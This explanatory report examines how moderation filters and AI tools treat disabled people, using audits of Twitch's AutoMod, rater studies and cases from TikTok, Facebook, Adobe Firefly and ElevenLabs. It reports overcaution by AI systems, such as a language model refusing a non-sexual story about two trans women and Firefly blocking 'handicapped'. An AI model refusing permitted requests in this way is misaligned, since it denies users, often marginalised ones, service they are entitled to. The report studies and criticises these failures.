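Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers type messages in a chat beside the video. Its moderation tool, AutoMod, uses machine learning to pick out suspect messages and holds them until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers can set separate filters for disability, misogyny, sexuality and gender, and race and religion, each on a scale from no filtering to maximum filtering.

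Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod between December 2024 and January 2025. They set up private streams that nobody else could see and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. Three of the datasets identified the group under attack, which let the researchers test the disability filter separately. At maximum filtering, it let most of the abuse through:

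| Dataset | Hateful messages about disability | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| DynaHate, written by people to fool classifiers | 561 | 55.8% |
| SBIC, posts from social media | 219 | 77.6% |
| ToxiGen, written by a language model, mostly without slurs | 2,814 | 97.1% |
| All three | 3,594 | 89.4% |

The disability filter caught 10.6% of the abuse it was meant to catch, the lowest share of the four filters, while the misogyny filter caught the highest, 19.0%. This ranking mostly reflects which datasets the messages came from. More than three quarters of the disability messages came from ToxiGen, where every filter caught less than 7%. On DynaHate, the disability filter did better than the other three. The SBIC figure is probably the most relevant to real chat. Some of those posts may be borderline, though, because the researchers counted a post as hateful if its average offensiveness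 score was at least 0.5 out of 1.

AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect bigotry. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC posts that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the ordinary name of the group in each post with a slur. AutoMod then caught all 110.

Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. To test this, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o put them into positive, neutral or educational sentences. One sentence said that all LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at the middle setting, "some filtering", and 98.5% at the maximum. The researchers don't report how many sentences were about disability.

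Those rates are also much higher than they would be in ordinary chat, because the researchers picked phrases likely to cause problems for the filters. With all four filters at maximum, AutoMod wrongly blocked 16% of the harmless messages across the four datasets. The rate ranged from 2% in ToxiGen to 41% in DynaHate. Again, there is no separate figure for disability.

Abusers can also disguise their words. AutoMod caught all 50 sensitive phrases in their normal spelling, but only 22% when the researchers added spaces inside words and 4% when they replaced some letters with asterisks. Abusers have a reason to try such tricks, but a disabled viewer describing her own life probably wouldn't expect to need them, so a filter that reacts to words may be easier for abusers to get past than for her.

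Shukla and colleagues found that general-purpose language models given Twitch's guidelines did better than AutoMod. They told Twitch about their findings before publishing, and Twitch may have improved AutoMod since.

### How disabled people rate the same comments

Research datasets usually rely on labels from people who may not be disabled. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, first posted in 2024, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) asked disabled people instead. They collected 200 comments and classed 175 as ableist and 25 as not. Nearly two thirds of the ableist comments were implicit, such as patronising praise or invasive questions. The raters, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans, each scored up to ten comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and ableism.

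Disabled people rated the ableist comments far more toxic than three toxicity classifiers did. Their average rating was 7.07. The paper's text gives the classifiers' average as 2.46, but its table of results lists 3.34 for Perspective, 3.39 for Microsoft's service and 4.03 for OpenAI's.

But the gap is hard to interpret. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, while the participants rated how toxic it was. A comment that everyone finds mildly rude could correctly get a high score from Perspective and a low rating from people. The researchers also collected many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something ableist, so one would expect disabled participants to give high ratings.

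Comparing how classifiers and people ranked the comments avoids the problem of scale. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation with disabled people's ratings was 0.36 for Perspective, 0.56 for Microsoft and 0.57 for OpenAI. The classifiers therefore disagreed with disabled people about which comments were worse, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

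Language models from 2024 came closer to disabled people's average ratings:

| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |

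Claude rated both ableist and harmless comments as more ableist than disabled people did, while Gemini rated the ableist comments as less ableist than they did. A filter based on Claude would therefore tend to block more harmless comments, and one based on Gemini would tend to miss more abuse.

Some individual comments show much larger differences. Disabled people rated the toxicity of the remark about autism being a gift at 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. Another comment pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Disabled people rated its ableism at 1.33, but Claude rated it at 6.6 and Llama at 6.0. A filter using those ratings could block someone for objecting to a slur. The evidence on harmless comments is limited, though, because the study included only 25 of them, and comments in the study received an average of six or seven ratings each from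 disabled people.

The models also generated explanations for their ratings, and 40 other disabled people judged a sample of 100. They liked the brevity of some and thought the models recognised common insults, but they found many explanations vague, clinical or condescending. One comment claimed that blind people can't get migraines from light. Claude's explanation was that this showed a "fundamental misunderstanding of disability", a description that would fit almost any comment in the study. A disabled participant instead explained that many legally blind people have some sight. Another participant described the models' explanations as "condemnation with no explanation". Participants worried that a patronising explanation could make the commenter more hostile to disabled people.

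A later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), was more favourable to AI. Disabled people compared GPT-4o's notes on ableist language with notes by trained members of the disability community. Participants agreed with both equally often but preferred the AI's, partly because its style was more accessible. Participants in Phutane and colleagues' study saw only AI explanations, and might have criticised human ones too.

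### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a classifier gives "I'm a proud aspie" a score of 0.6 and "You're so brave to leave the house" a score of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks the autistic person's statement and allows the insult. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would block both, and raising it to 0.7 would allow both. No threshold would block only the insult, because the harmless statement has the higher score.

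These invented figures show how raising the threshold could affect two groups:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's harmless posts wrongly blocked | 2% | 0.5% |
| Group B's harmless posts wrongly blocked | 8% | 3% |
| Gap between the groups | 6 points | 2.5 points |
| Group B's rate divided by group A's | 4 | 6 |
| Abuse caught | 80% | 60% |

Whether the higher threshold is fairer depends on the measure. The gap between the shares of harmless posts that the two groups lose has shrunk from 6 percentage points to 2.5, but group B is now six times as likely as group A to lose a harmless post, up from four times. If both groups wrote the same number of harmless posts, group B's speech suppression ratio, which compares a group's rate with the overall rate, would also rise slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7.

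This can easily happen in practice. With a high threshold, the filter wrongly blocks only the harmless posts with the most extreme scores, and a group whose posts tend to score higher may make up an even larger share of those. A developer who reports only the gap could accurately announce an improvement, while a critic using the ratio could accurately report that the same filter has become more discriminatory.

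The gap seems more useful for judging how much speech a group loses. Group B now loses 3 harmless posts in 100 instead of 8, and its members would presumably welcome that even though group A has gained proportionally more. The ratio better shows that the classifier still treats the groups differently. But neither measure includes missed abuse, so a filter that blocked nothing would have no gap.

Suppose disabled people write 10,000 harmless posts and receive 1,000 abusive ones. Raising the filter's blocking threshold saves 500 of their posts from wrongful blocking but lets through 200 more abusive ones. This benefits them only if a missed abusive post does less than 2.5 times the harm of a wrongful block. If they received 5,000 abusive posts, the change would let through 1,000 more, and it would benefit them only if a missed abusive post did less than half the harm of a wrongful block. The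 same threshold could therefore suit a quiet support group but not a disabled streamer targeted by trolls.

Services differ widely in how they balance missing hateful statements against wrongly flagging harmless ones. On ToxiGen's statements about all groups, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Google's service missed 35.5% and wrongly flagged 39.1%. Perspective usually gave hateful statements higher scores than harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Of the five services, only Perspective offered developers detailed guidance on choosing a threshold, and it is about to close.

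A stricter filter may achieve little when the classifier can't recognise the abuse. On a dataset of veiled hate speech, moving AutoMod from "some filtering" to the maximum raised the share caught from 6.31% to 6.42%. The same change raised the share of positive and educational sentences blocked from 89.5% to 98.5%. The two tests used different messages, but a streamer who chose the maximum to protect disabled viewers would probably have silenced more of them while adding almost no protection against veiled insults.

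### Which error matters more

In *Why Content Moderation Must Account for Disability*, technology lawyer Neogi (2025) argues that platforms should treat ableism as a specific and under-addressed harm. Neogi blames the problem largely on platforms that don't recognise ableism as hate speech and so give users no way to get it removed. Disabled people then have to block abusers, report them or argue with them, and many start to censor themselves. Phutane and colleagues cite research in which some disabled people had left their online communities. This is the strongest reason to give missed abuse priority over wrongful blocks, which usually remove a single post, because abuse that drives people away also prevents all their later posts.

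However, wrongful blocks can drive people away too. Hartmann and colleagues cite research linking the wrongful removal of disability content to self-censorship and to people leaving platforms. They treat both errors as serious and don't say either is neglected, but the way researchers and companies test filters suggests that wrongful blocking gets less attention. Phutane and colleagues' dataset had seven ableist comments for every harmless one. The Twitch audit reports how much abuse of disabled people AutoMod missed, but not how many harmless messages about disability it blocked. OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 included no acceptable prompts. Other people can also see abuse and complain about it, whereas often only the writer knows about a wrongful block.

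Both errors can affect the same person at once. Neogi describes a study of 20 blind TikTok users, some of whom replied angrily to people harassing them about their disability. In some cases TikTok flagged the blind users for bullying and took no action against the harassers. Stricter filtering of the same kind could have made things worse for these users. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) cites several studies that found that platforms fail to curb ableist speech and also suppress disability advocacy.

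The case for prioritising missed abuse over wrongful blocks is strongest on social platforms. An insult in a live chat reaches everybody watching, including the person it targets. If AutoMod holds a harmless message, a moderator can release it. A private chatbot shows an ableist joke first to the user who asked for it, though that user may post it elsewhere. When a chatbot wrongly blocks a disabled person's question, that person gets no answer, and there is usually no moderator to reverse the block. A developer who copies a social platform's threshold into a chatbot may therefore be accepting too many wrongful blocks. Disabled people will also disagree about how much abuse they would tolerate to speak freely, which is one argument for letting users set their own filters.

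## How wrongful blocking harms dignity and erases groups

A wheelchair user who wanted a sticker lost little of practical value when Firefly dropped the word "handicapped". But the user wrote in Adobe's forum that "This feels like discrimination", because "someone found technical terms for people like me offensive". A false positive rate counts that block the same as Firefly's block on "stampede", which another user found funny, so it can't show whether one did more harm than the other.

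### Insult, erasure, unequal service and loss of self-description

In the sticker case, Firefly's message insulted the user by treating a word they have to use every day as a breach of the rules. This is a dignity harm, meaning treatment that marks a person or their identity as offensive, shameful or of lesser worth. The day after Adobe's first reply, a commenter objected to people taking offence on others' behalf: "We are handicapped, not 5 years old." The commenter told Adobe to ask a handicapped employee about the word.

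Erasure is a group's absence, or near absence, from what a system can understand, say or show. For *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (2025), Ungless, Dev and colleagues asked a language model for a story about two transgender women. It refused on the ground that it was not supposed to write anything sexually suggestive, although the request was not sexual. The researchers also surveyed 120 trans and nonbinary Americans and held workshops with 20 experts from the community. One expert said that such refusals treat trans people as "inherently controversial or taboo" and in effect nonexistent. A model would have to refuse most such stories to erase the group, and this example doesn't show how often it refuses them. The study did not cover disability.

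Joyce Esser's case is an example of unequal service. Esser, a British woman with motor neuron disease, which gradually destroys muscle control, speaks by typing sentences for a copy of her old voice made with ElevenLabs software. According to MIT Technology Review, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025), ElevenLabs warned her about inappropriate language after she typed "get your arse in gear" and a joke about her knickers. The next day, she says, "a human banned me". Latin Times (2025) quotes her reaction: "I'd just got my voice back and now they'd taken it away from me." It also reports that the company's policy had no explicit rule against swearing. ElevenLabs later apologised and restored her account.

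If a person imposed the ban on Esser, software may only have flagged her words. ElevenLabs might also have banned any other customer for the same words. But Esser lost the ability to speak in her own voice, whereas most customers would have lost a tool for making recordings.

A filter can also make more mistakes about some people without reacting to their identity. For *I Got Flagged for Supposed Bullying*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2024) interviewed the 20 blind TikTok users whose clashes with harassers Neogi describes. One woman said her face is often at the top of the screen because she can't see well enough to frame the shot. When she wore a strapless dress, TikTok flagged her video, apparently mistaking her for a naked child.

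People lose control of how they describe themselves when they have to change their words to get past a filter. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) cites a video creator who lost the advertising income from a video and got it back by removing "blindness" from its title. One of the women in Lyu and colleagues' study posted a video about her abusive father, with captions that quoted him, and TikTok immediately removed it as hate speech. TikTok did not remove the video when she reposted it without captions, but she then had to message a friend with a hearing impairment to explain what it said. Both cases come from social media. The equivalent with a chatbot would be rewording a question about one's own life until the chatbot answers it.

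### Where these harms fit in existing classifications

Researchers commonly divide the harms of algorithms into allocative and representational ones. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) describe allocative harms as unequal access to resources or other material benefits, such as jobs and loans. Representational harms are less tangible and include damage to a group's reputation or standing. In one of their examples, an algorithm labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. There is no allocative harm, but the applicant may think less of themselves.

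Wang and colleagues use a five-category scheme that Shelby and colleagues published in 2023. Its definition of representational harm is narrower, covering only cases where a system reproduces an existing social hierarchy. It also includes quality-of-service harm, in which a system works less well for some people, who then have to put in extra effort or go without. Under this scheme, insult and erasure are representational harms, and Esser's ban fits best under quality of service. Losing one's self-description can fall under several categories. The review lists the creator who removed "blindness" from his title under economic loss, which is an allocative harm.

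For their review, Wang and colleagues searched research from 2019 to 2023, mostly from computing conferences and journals, and kept 76 of 423 publications. In these they found 175 instances of harm to disabled people, which they grouped into 48 patterns. Over-filtering appears in several of their categories. Classifiers that mark mentions of disability as toxic come under "demeaning social groups". So does a case in which a moderation system shut down a deaf woman's livestream because she had raised her middle finger, when she had only meant to refer to the finger. A table in the review lists the same case under "alienating social groups". The review classes TikTok's removal of a video for bullying as a political and civic harm. The video's maker had said that a Black disabled woman should play a certain character.

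Because the cases are scattered like this, the review can't show how common over-filtering is compared with other harms. Allocative harms made up only 10% of the instances, but the researchers warn against treating such shares as real-world frequencies, because they chose publications that focus on individual users' experiences. Most of the publications also predate the widespread use of chatbots.

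Chien and Danks criticise most definitions of representational harm for looking only at behaviour, and would also include changes in what people believe and feel. On that view, a refusal is evidence of what the system did, but showing that it harmed someone requires further evidence about that person.

### Epistemic injustice and the 2026 audit

Some researchers describe wrongful filtering as epistemic injustice, an idea from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) quotes her 2007 description of its central form as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". This form, testimonial injustice, occurs when a listener believes a speaker less than they should because of prejudice about who the speaker is. For example, a doctor might doubt a patient's account of chest pain because the patient has a psychiatric diagnosis.

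Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts that people need to make sense of their own experience. *Equity Bias* (2026) gives Fricker's example of women in the 1960s who faced sexual harassment at work before it had a name. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes this from testimonial injustice, which concerns how much credibility a speaker gets.

Stranisci and colleagues use "epistemic injustice" in the title of their audit of training filters and guardrail models, though they do not cite Fricker. They use "epistemic erasure" to mean that filters disproportionately remove mentions of marginalised groups before training and guardrails suppress them again once the model is in use.

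That is not testimonial injustice as Fricker defines it. The audit counted sentences that mention a group, whoever wrote them, and an escort advert that mentions women may not be a woman's testimony. Some sentences were closer to what Fricker describes. When the two students explained why they would keep a sentence, 16 of the 500 sentences fell under "first-person testimony", compared with 76 under "practical information" and 54 under "political viewpoint". But those labels do not show whose testimony it was or why a system flagged it. Filters also classify text by whether it is harmful, not by whether its author is believable. They can reproduce the prejudices of the people who write the lists or label the examples, but the audit did not trace its results to those people.

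The audit doesn't demonstrate hermeneutical injustice either. A model trained without trans people's writing might lack concepts that trans people use, but Stranisci and colleagues did not train one. Even if it did lack them, trans people would still have their own words, whereas the women in Fricker's example had none. Such a gap would matter more if the public learned concepts from chatbots. *Equity Bias* argues that this is already happening to some extent, because people increasingly use generative models as search engines. The audit's figures are evidence of unequal flagging, which could contribute to epistemic injustice but does not establish it.

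TikTok flagged a blind user's reply to a harasser as bullying, then rejected the user's appeal, saying that the video was still wrong. It looks as if TikTok discounted the user's account of what happened, but it may have believed the user and applied a rule that makes no allowance for provocation. Adobe, by contrast, accepted what wheelchair users told it about the word "handicapped".

### From a silent model to stigma

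Xu and colleagues found that detoxifying GPT-2 made it worse at handling African American English and words such as "gay" and "Muslim". They say speakers of African American English might have to switch to White-aligned English to get good results. They call this a microaggression, a small slight that reflects a group's lower standing, and argue that it could put people off using such systems at all.

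They also argue that when a system silences someone's identity, the person may come to see that identity as shameful, with long-term effects on their health. The lack of informed discussion may also strengthen other people's prejudice. Their example is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

The evidence for these steps varies a great deal:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
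| Detoxified models handle the dialect and identity words worse | Measured in GPT-2 |
| Speakers change dialect to be understood | Conjecture; the study observed no users |
| Having to change dialect causes psychological harm | Research on slights from other people, not from models |
| Silence about an identity leads to self-stigma and poor health | Conjecture; the paper cites nothing for this step, and research on stereotypes gives only indirect support |
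| Avoiding a dialect or identity strengthens prejudice in society | Scholarship on treating the dialect as "bad" English, but no test with models |

Chien and Danks list studies in which racial stereotypes caused distress and led people to neglect basic needs, and in which the fear of confirming a stereotype led to social anxiety and avoidance. *Ignorance is not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how online hate and microaggressions affect disabled people. The effects include distress, anxiety about posting and self-censorship.

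In those studies, however, people were reacting to stereotypes or to other people's remarks. A chatbot's refusal is more ambiguous, because a deaf person whose question is refused might conclude either that deafness is a shameful subject or that the software is stupid. The second conclusion does no obvious damage to self-respect, and many complaints on Adobe's forum are of that kind.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give some deaf volunteers a chatbot that refuses questions containing the word "deaf", and others one that refuses just as often but reports a technical fault as the reason. The volunteers would then answer one of the established questionnaires on stress or social anxiety that Chien and Danks recommend adapting. One session would probably have too small an effect to detect, and testing the claim about long-term health would require following people for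 years.

### Disabled people disagree about which words to block

The wheelchair users on Adobe's forum wanted Adobe to allow the word "handicapped", but they did not quite agree about whether it was offensive. One accepted that it can be used as an insult. The writer who said "not 5 years old" denied that it was derogatory "in any way for us". Another forum member suggested trying "disabled" or "wheelchair bound", although many style guides advise against "wheelchair bound".

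Heung and colleagues interviewed 23 disabled social media users in North America and Europe and then discussed possible filters with them in groups. One man had asked someone to stop saying "hearing impaired", explaining that deaf people mostly prefer other terms, such as "deaf". The person thanked him, but others called his explanation a lie and sent him mocking messages.

The same man had set up his own filter to hide the "r-word", a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. He had also tried a ready-made filter on Twitch, but it removed words he did not consider offensive. Another participant blocked "faker" because strangers kept accusing her of pretending to be disabled. A third blocked "herbal" to stop adverts for miracle cures, but worried about losing genuine comments about herbal tea. Several participants feared that AI filters would remove reclaimed words. All of them had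 chosen to disclose their disability online, so people who keep theirs private may feel differently.

These people did not object to blocking words as such. A personal filter hides a word only from the person who chose to block it, while Adobe's list blocked the same words for every user. Blocking "handicapped" also gave little protection to people who dislike the word, since they could choose not to type it. It could have prevented some insulting pictures, but a ban on such pictures would not have needed to cover a wheelchair symbol.

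### Can a mistake be an insult?

One could argue that a filter's mistakes express no contempt, because a filter has no feelings about anybody. For example, nobody would see a judgment on rowers in the mistake described in *Innocent insert object request 'violates firefly guidelines'* (Useful Productions, April 2026). Useful Productions complained that Adobe Express had refused to add a single scull, a type of rowing boat, to a photograph of a river, and had shown an error message about words that violated Firefly's guidelines.

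The objection holds for accidents like that one, but the wording of the message can cause offence. A user reported in May 2023 that Firefly rejected "Ali" in a prompt about Ali Baba. Firefly also removed the names of some celebrities, so the block may have been meant to protect the boxer Muhammad Ali. A man called Ali would still have read that his name violated the guidelines. A message saying that Firefly doesn't draw famous people would have been much less insulting.

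Blocking "handicapped" was a different kind of mistake, because Adobe had listed the word as potentially derogatory. People made that judgment, and the software applied it to a wheelchair user. Those people evidently meant well, so it would be wrong to accuse them of contempt. The wheelchair users' complaint was closer to one of condescension, and it still holds despite the objection. It concerns the people who choose the words and write the messages, and it becomes stronger if they leave a mistake in place after users have reported it.

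Users can rephrase or go elsewhere, but rephrasing isn't always easy. Replacing a word like "stampede" is easy if the user knows it is blocked, but Firefly did not name the word. In April 2023, an Adobe employee explained in the same thread that naming it might encourage people to keep testing the rules. Rephrasing can also take longer for Esser and others with motor neuron disease, who may have to pick out each letter by hand or with their eyes. A synonym isn't always a substitute either, since someone who calls himself autistic may not accept "a person with autism" as a description of himself.

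Going elsewhere helps only if another service has different rules and is easy to switch to. Four of the five image generators that Riccio and colleagues tested rejected a portrait of an anorexic person. Esser could perhaps have rebuilt her voice with another company, but she would have had no voice of her own in the meantime. Being able to go elsewhere weakens the case against an isolated block with an obvious way round it, but does much less to excuse repeated blocks, or blocks on a person's name for themselves or their main means of speaking.

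Filters also wrongly flag text about dominant groups. Proebsting and colleagues found that text about men or white people had the highest speech suppression ratios with some services. Filters therefore do not always treat marginalised groups worst, and anyone who alleges unequal treatment needs error rates for the group and service in question.

Blocking "handicapped" as derogatory would be insulting even if Firefly made twice as many mistakes about men. Blocking "Christian" or "white" as derogatory would be insulting too. But most wrongful flags on text about men probably aren't insulting. If a filter rejects a film plot about soldiers for its violence, few men will conclude that being a man is shameful. When a model treats a story about two trans women as sexual, however, it repeats a stereotype that trans women are likely to have met many times.

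That difference is a reason to expect more harm to marginalised groups, but a definition can't settle whether they are harmed more. Under Shelby and colleagues' scheme, a harm counts as representational only if it reproduces an existing hierarchy, so marginalised groups would be counted as suffering more of it whatever their members felt. Evidence has to come from the people affected, and Ungless and colleagues collected some from trans and nonbinary people. For disabled people and generative AI, the direct evidence of insult is still mostly a handful of forum posts and news reports.

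## Effects on public discussion

Alongside their tests of Perspective in 2020, Hutchinson and colleagues argued that a wrongful block can also affect people who would have read the post. Disabled people are more likely than others to write about disability, so a classifier biased against the subject would remove more of their comments and make it harder for them to take part in online forums as equals. People reading or searching those forums would find fewer mentions of disability, which already gets little public attention. The researchers thought this could make people less aware of how common disability is, and that this awareness influences attitudes.

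The argument could extend to policy, which public attitudes may influence, and to later AI models, which will learn from a written record with less about disability in it. Each extension needs its own evidence, because a filter could silence many writers without changing what the public thinks.

The effect on discussion depends largely on how a website uses its classifier. Hutchinson and colleagues described three hypothetical cases. In the first, software removes comments without human review. In the second, human moderators review comments in order of their classifier scores. Suppose 1,000 comments await approval, moderators clear 100 an hour starting with the lowest scores, and the word "deaf" moves a harmless comment from 50th place to 800th. It would appear after eight hours instead of half an hour, and the discussion might be over by then. In the third case, software asks writers to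 reconsider their wording before they post. The site removes nothing, but people writing about disability would get more of these requests and might find them disrespectful.

### Posts that platforms hid or rejected

The best-known case of reduced visibility involved rules for human moderators, not a biased classifier. In December 2019, the German journalists Köver and Reuter reported in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* that, according to leaked instructions, TikTok had told its moderators to limit the reach of videos by disabled people, whatever the videos contained. Moderators marked these videos "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the user's own country. For a German user, that cut the possible audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million.

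TikTok had a stricter rule for users it considered especially vulnerable, and gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down's syndrome as examples. Once these users' videos passed a certain number of views, TikTok stopped recommending them in its main feed. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether somebody in a 15-second video was autistic.

TikTok replied that it had chosen the rules early on to prevent bullying, had never meant them to last, and had replaced them with more nuanced ones. The leaked documents showed that the old rules applied until at least September 2019. TikTok would not say whether it had consulted disability organisations about the new rules. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) cites reporting by The Intercept from March 2020 as a sign that the practice continued.

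TikTok's own policy required these limits, so they were not over-filtering, but they show that a platform can hide a group without its members noticing. TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users", some of them fat or queer. One woman on the list had indeed been bullied, receiving hateful comments for months after two of her dance videos went viral. She had also gained followers who saw her as a role model, and she said this had made her stronger. Constantin Grosch of the disability group AbilityWatch argued that measures against bullying should restrict the bullying and not its victims.

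Facebook's rejection of adverts for adaptive clothing (clothing designed for disabled people) involved automated mistakes. The New York Times' *Why Is Facebook Rejecting These Fashion Ads?* (2021) described the experiences of seven small companies. One of them, Yarrow, unintentionally ran something close to a controlled test when it submitted four series of adverts for trousers, each with one version showing a woman standing and another showing a woman in a wheelchair. Every time, Facebook approved the standing version and rejected the wheelchair version under a rule against promoting medical products. Yarrow appealed, and Facebook took about ten days to admit each mistake. The trousers in the two versions had different cuts, but neither pair was a medical product.

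The owner of Patti + Ricky, an online marketplace, said that Facebook had mistaken at least 200 of the marketplace's roughly 1,000 products for medical equipment. This is the closest figure to an error rate, but there is no comparable figure for ordinary clothes. Some adaptive products, such as covers for ostomy bags, are also close enough to medical equipment that a careful person might hesitate over how to classify them.

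Facebook apologised, restored several of the listings and said it was working to improve its systems. It also said that automation largely controlled both initial decisions and appeals. Corrections did not reliably prevent further mistakes. Slick Chicks, which makes adaptive underwear, sent about 30 emails and started a petition before Facebook unblocked links to its website in December 2018. In March 2020 Facebook rejected the company's photograph of a woman in a wheelchair demonstrating a bra, this time as adult content.

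Human reviewers don't always correct the filters' mistakes. In *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025), the Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of two Instagram posts. One was a personal account of an eating disorder, and the other was a mental health professional's advice on how to talk about the bodies of people who look underweight. Automated systems had flagged both posts, and human reviewers had agreed. Meta also barred the professional from broadcasting live or posting adverts for 30 days.

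Both users appealed. In each case one reviewer found no violation, a second could not load the images, and Meta left the posts down. It restored them only after the Board took up the cases, and it answered none of the Board's 14 questions.

The second removal came during Eating Disorders Awareness Week, which made it worse. The Oversight Board analysed more than 18,000 Instagram posts about awareness and recovery and found that their number rose sharply during that week each year. The sample contained only posts that were still visible, so it couldn't show how many Meta had removed.

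Ungless and colleagues surveyed 627 UK TikTok users who had posted at least once, 73 of them disabled. Their regressions controlled for gender, sexuality and, where it mattered, ethnicity. Compared with non-disabled users, disabled users had about 2.3 times the odds of reporting that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 2.7 times the odds of believing that it had suppressed something.

The survey also gives some support to the premise that disabled people talk more about disability. Of the disabled respondents, 28.8% had posted about being in a minority, compared with 12.2% of the others. But the question covered any minority, and its examples were queer and Black experiences, so some of those posts may not have been about disability. Only three disabled respondents, and none of the others, said that TikTok had removed such a post. These findings are self-reported, and people often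 infer suppression from low view counts.

### Changing words or giving up

Some of the clothing companies stopped advertising on Facebook. Facebook rejected about half the products that Abilitee Adaptive submitted, and the company resubmitted some of them five times with different wording before it gave up. FFora, which sells wheelchair accessories, also gave up. Mighty Well kept advertising but sometimes had to remove so many keywords that customers could hardly find the advert.

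Blind TikTok users described similar choices. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 60 visually impaired users over a year, and their study covers the 20 who had experienced moderation. Many of the users' videos explained blind people's lives to sighted viewers, who lose that explanation when a video disappears. One woman noticed that her videos got many more views when she used only her voice than when she danced on camera. She suspected that TikTok did not want to show blind people and wondered whether to stop showing her face. She may have been wrong about the cause, since view counts vary for many reasons. But if she did stop, viewers would see one fewer blind person, even if TikTok was not limiting her videos.

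Others keep posting but disguise their words, a practice known as algospeak. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) gives the examples of "unalive" for "suicide" and "le$bean" for "lesbian". *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) found through interviews that these substitutes helped users avoid penalties but often made it harder to make good videos. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) documents the practice in more recent TikTok posts.

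Substitutes also make posts harder for outsiders to find and understand. Someone just out of hospital after a suicide attempt who searches for "suicide" may miss other people's accounts that say "unalive". The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle puts symbols, numbers and asterisks in words to keep its reporting on TikTok. According to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, it avoids replacement words because they can be specific to one language or group. The altered spellings help sighted readers, but a screen reader may misread a word with an asterisk in the middle. Most of these examples concern sex, sexuality, suicide or news, so they are better evidence about mental health than about physical or sensory disability.

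There is less evidence that moderation makes people leave altogether. About 3% of respondents to the TikTok survey had stopped using the app, and only one person gave too much moderation as a reason. This counts against mass withdrawal, but the survey excluded people who had never posted and did not ask whether respondents had begun to post less or avoid certain subjects.

Wisniak argues that wrongful removals have a chilling effect, discouraging people from speaking about sensitive subjects at all. If so, the effect may depend more on people's beliefs about filters than on what the filters remove. Nonbinary respondents to the TikTok survey were more convinced than men that TikTok censors posts about social justice, yet none of them reported losing such a post. People evidently form these beliefs partly from other people's stories. Publicity about wrongful removals could therefore increase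 self-censorship, even as it puts pressure on companies to fix their filters.

### What readers miss

Some rough arithmetic suggests that self-censorship could matter more to readers than the blocking itself. In the audit of moderation services described earlier, OpenAI's API wrongly flagged roughly 9% of acceptable longer texts about disability and 3% of acceptable longer texts overall. Suppose a forum's users would write 100,000 acceptable posts, 1,000 of them about disability, and its filter made mistakes at those rates:

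| | Visible posts about disability | Other visible posts | Disability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.00% |
| Filter wrongly blocks 9% and 3% | 910 | 96,030 | 0.94% |
| Same filter, and writers hold back a third of posts about disability | 607 | 96,030 | 0.63% |

The filter removes posts about disability at three times the rate of other posts, but readers would hardly notice if the share of posts they see about disability fell from 1% to 0.94%. They might notice a fall to 0.63%, which would happen if people also held back a third of their posts about disability. That third is an invented figure, and replacing it with a real one would require finding out what people decided not to post. Members of a small support group might well notice even one missing post.

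Hutchinson and colleagues did not measure whether changes in visibility affect attitudes. They cite Scior's 2011 survey of research, which came out six years before Jigsaw launched Perspective, so it can't be evidence about the effects of toxicity filters. The number of mentions may also be the wrong measure. Many of the comments about mental illness in Jigsaw's data also mention guns, drugs or the police. If a filter removed only the abusive comments, readers would see mental illness mentioned less often and might think better of people who have it. If it removed patients' own accounts and kept politely worded comments that portray mentally ill people as dangerous, attitudes could get worse even if the number of mentions stayed the same.

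Researchers could test this directly by showing some volunteers a feed that includes posts a filter had wrongly removed, showing others the same feed without those posts, and asking both groups about disability some weeks later.

The link to policy is even more speculative. Slick Chicks' petition had about 800 signatures when Facebook lifted its ban, which suggests that public complaints can change a company's decision if enough people see them, although Facebook never said the petition was the reason. Laws on benefits or access are much harder to change, and so many other things influence them that a filter's effect would be very hard to isolate.

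### Text that an assistant never writes

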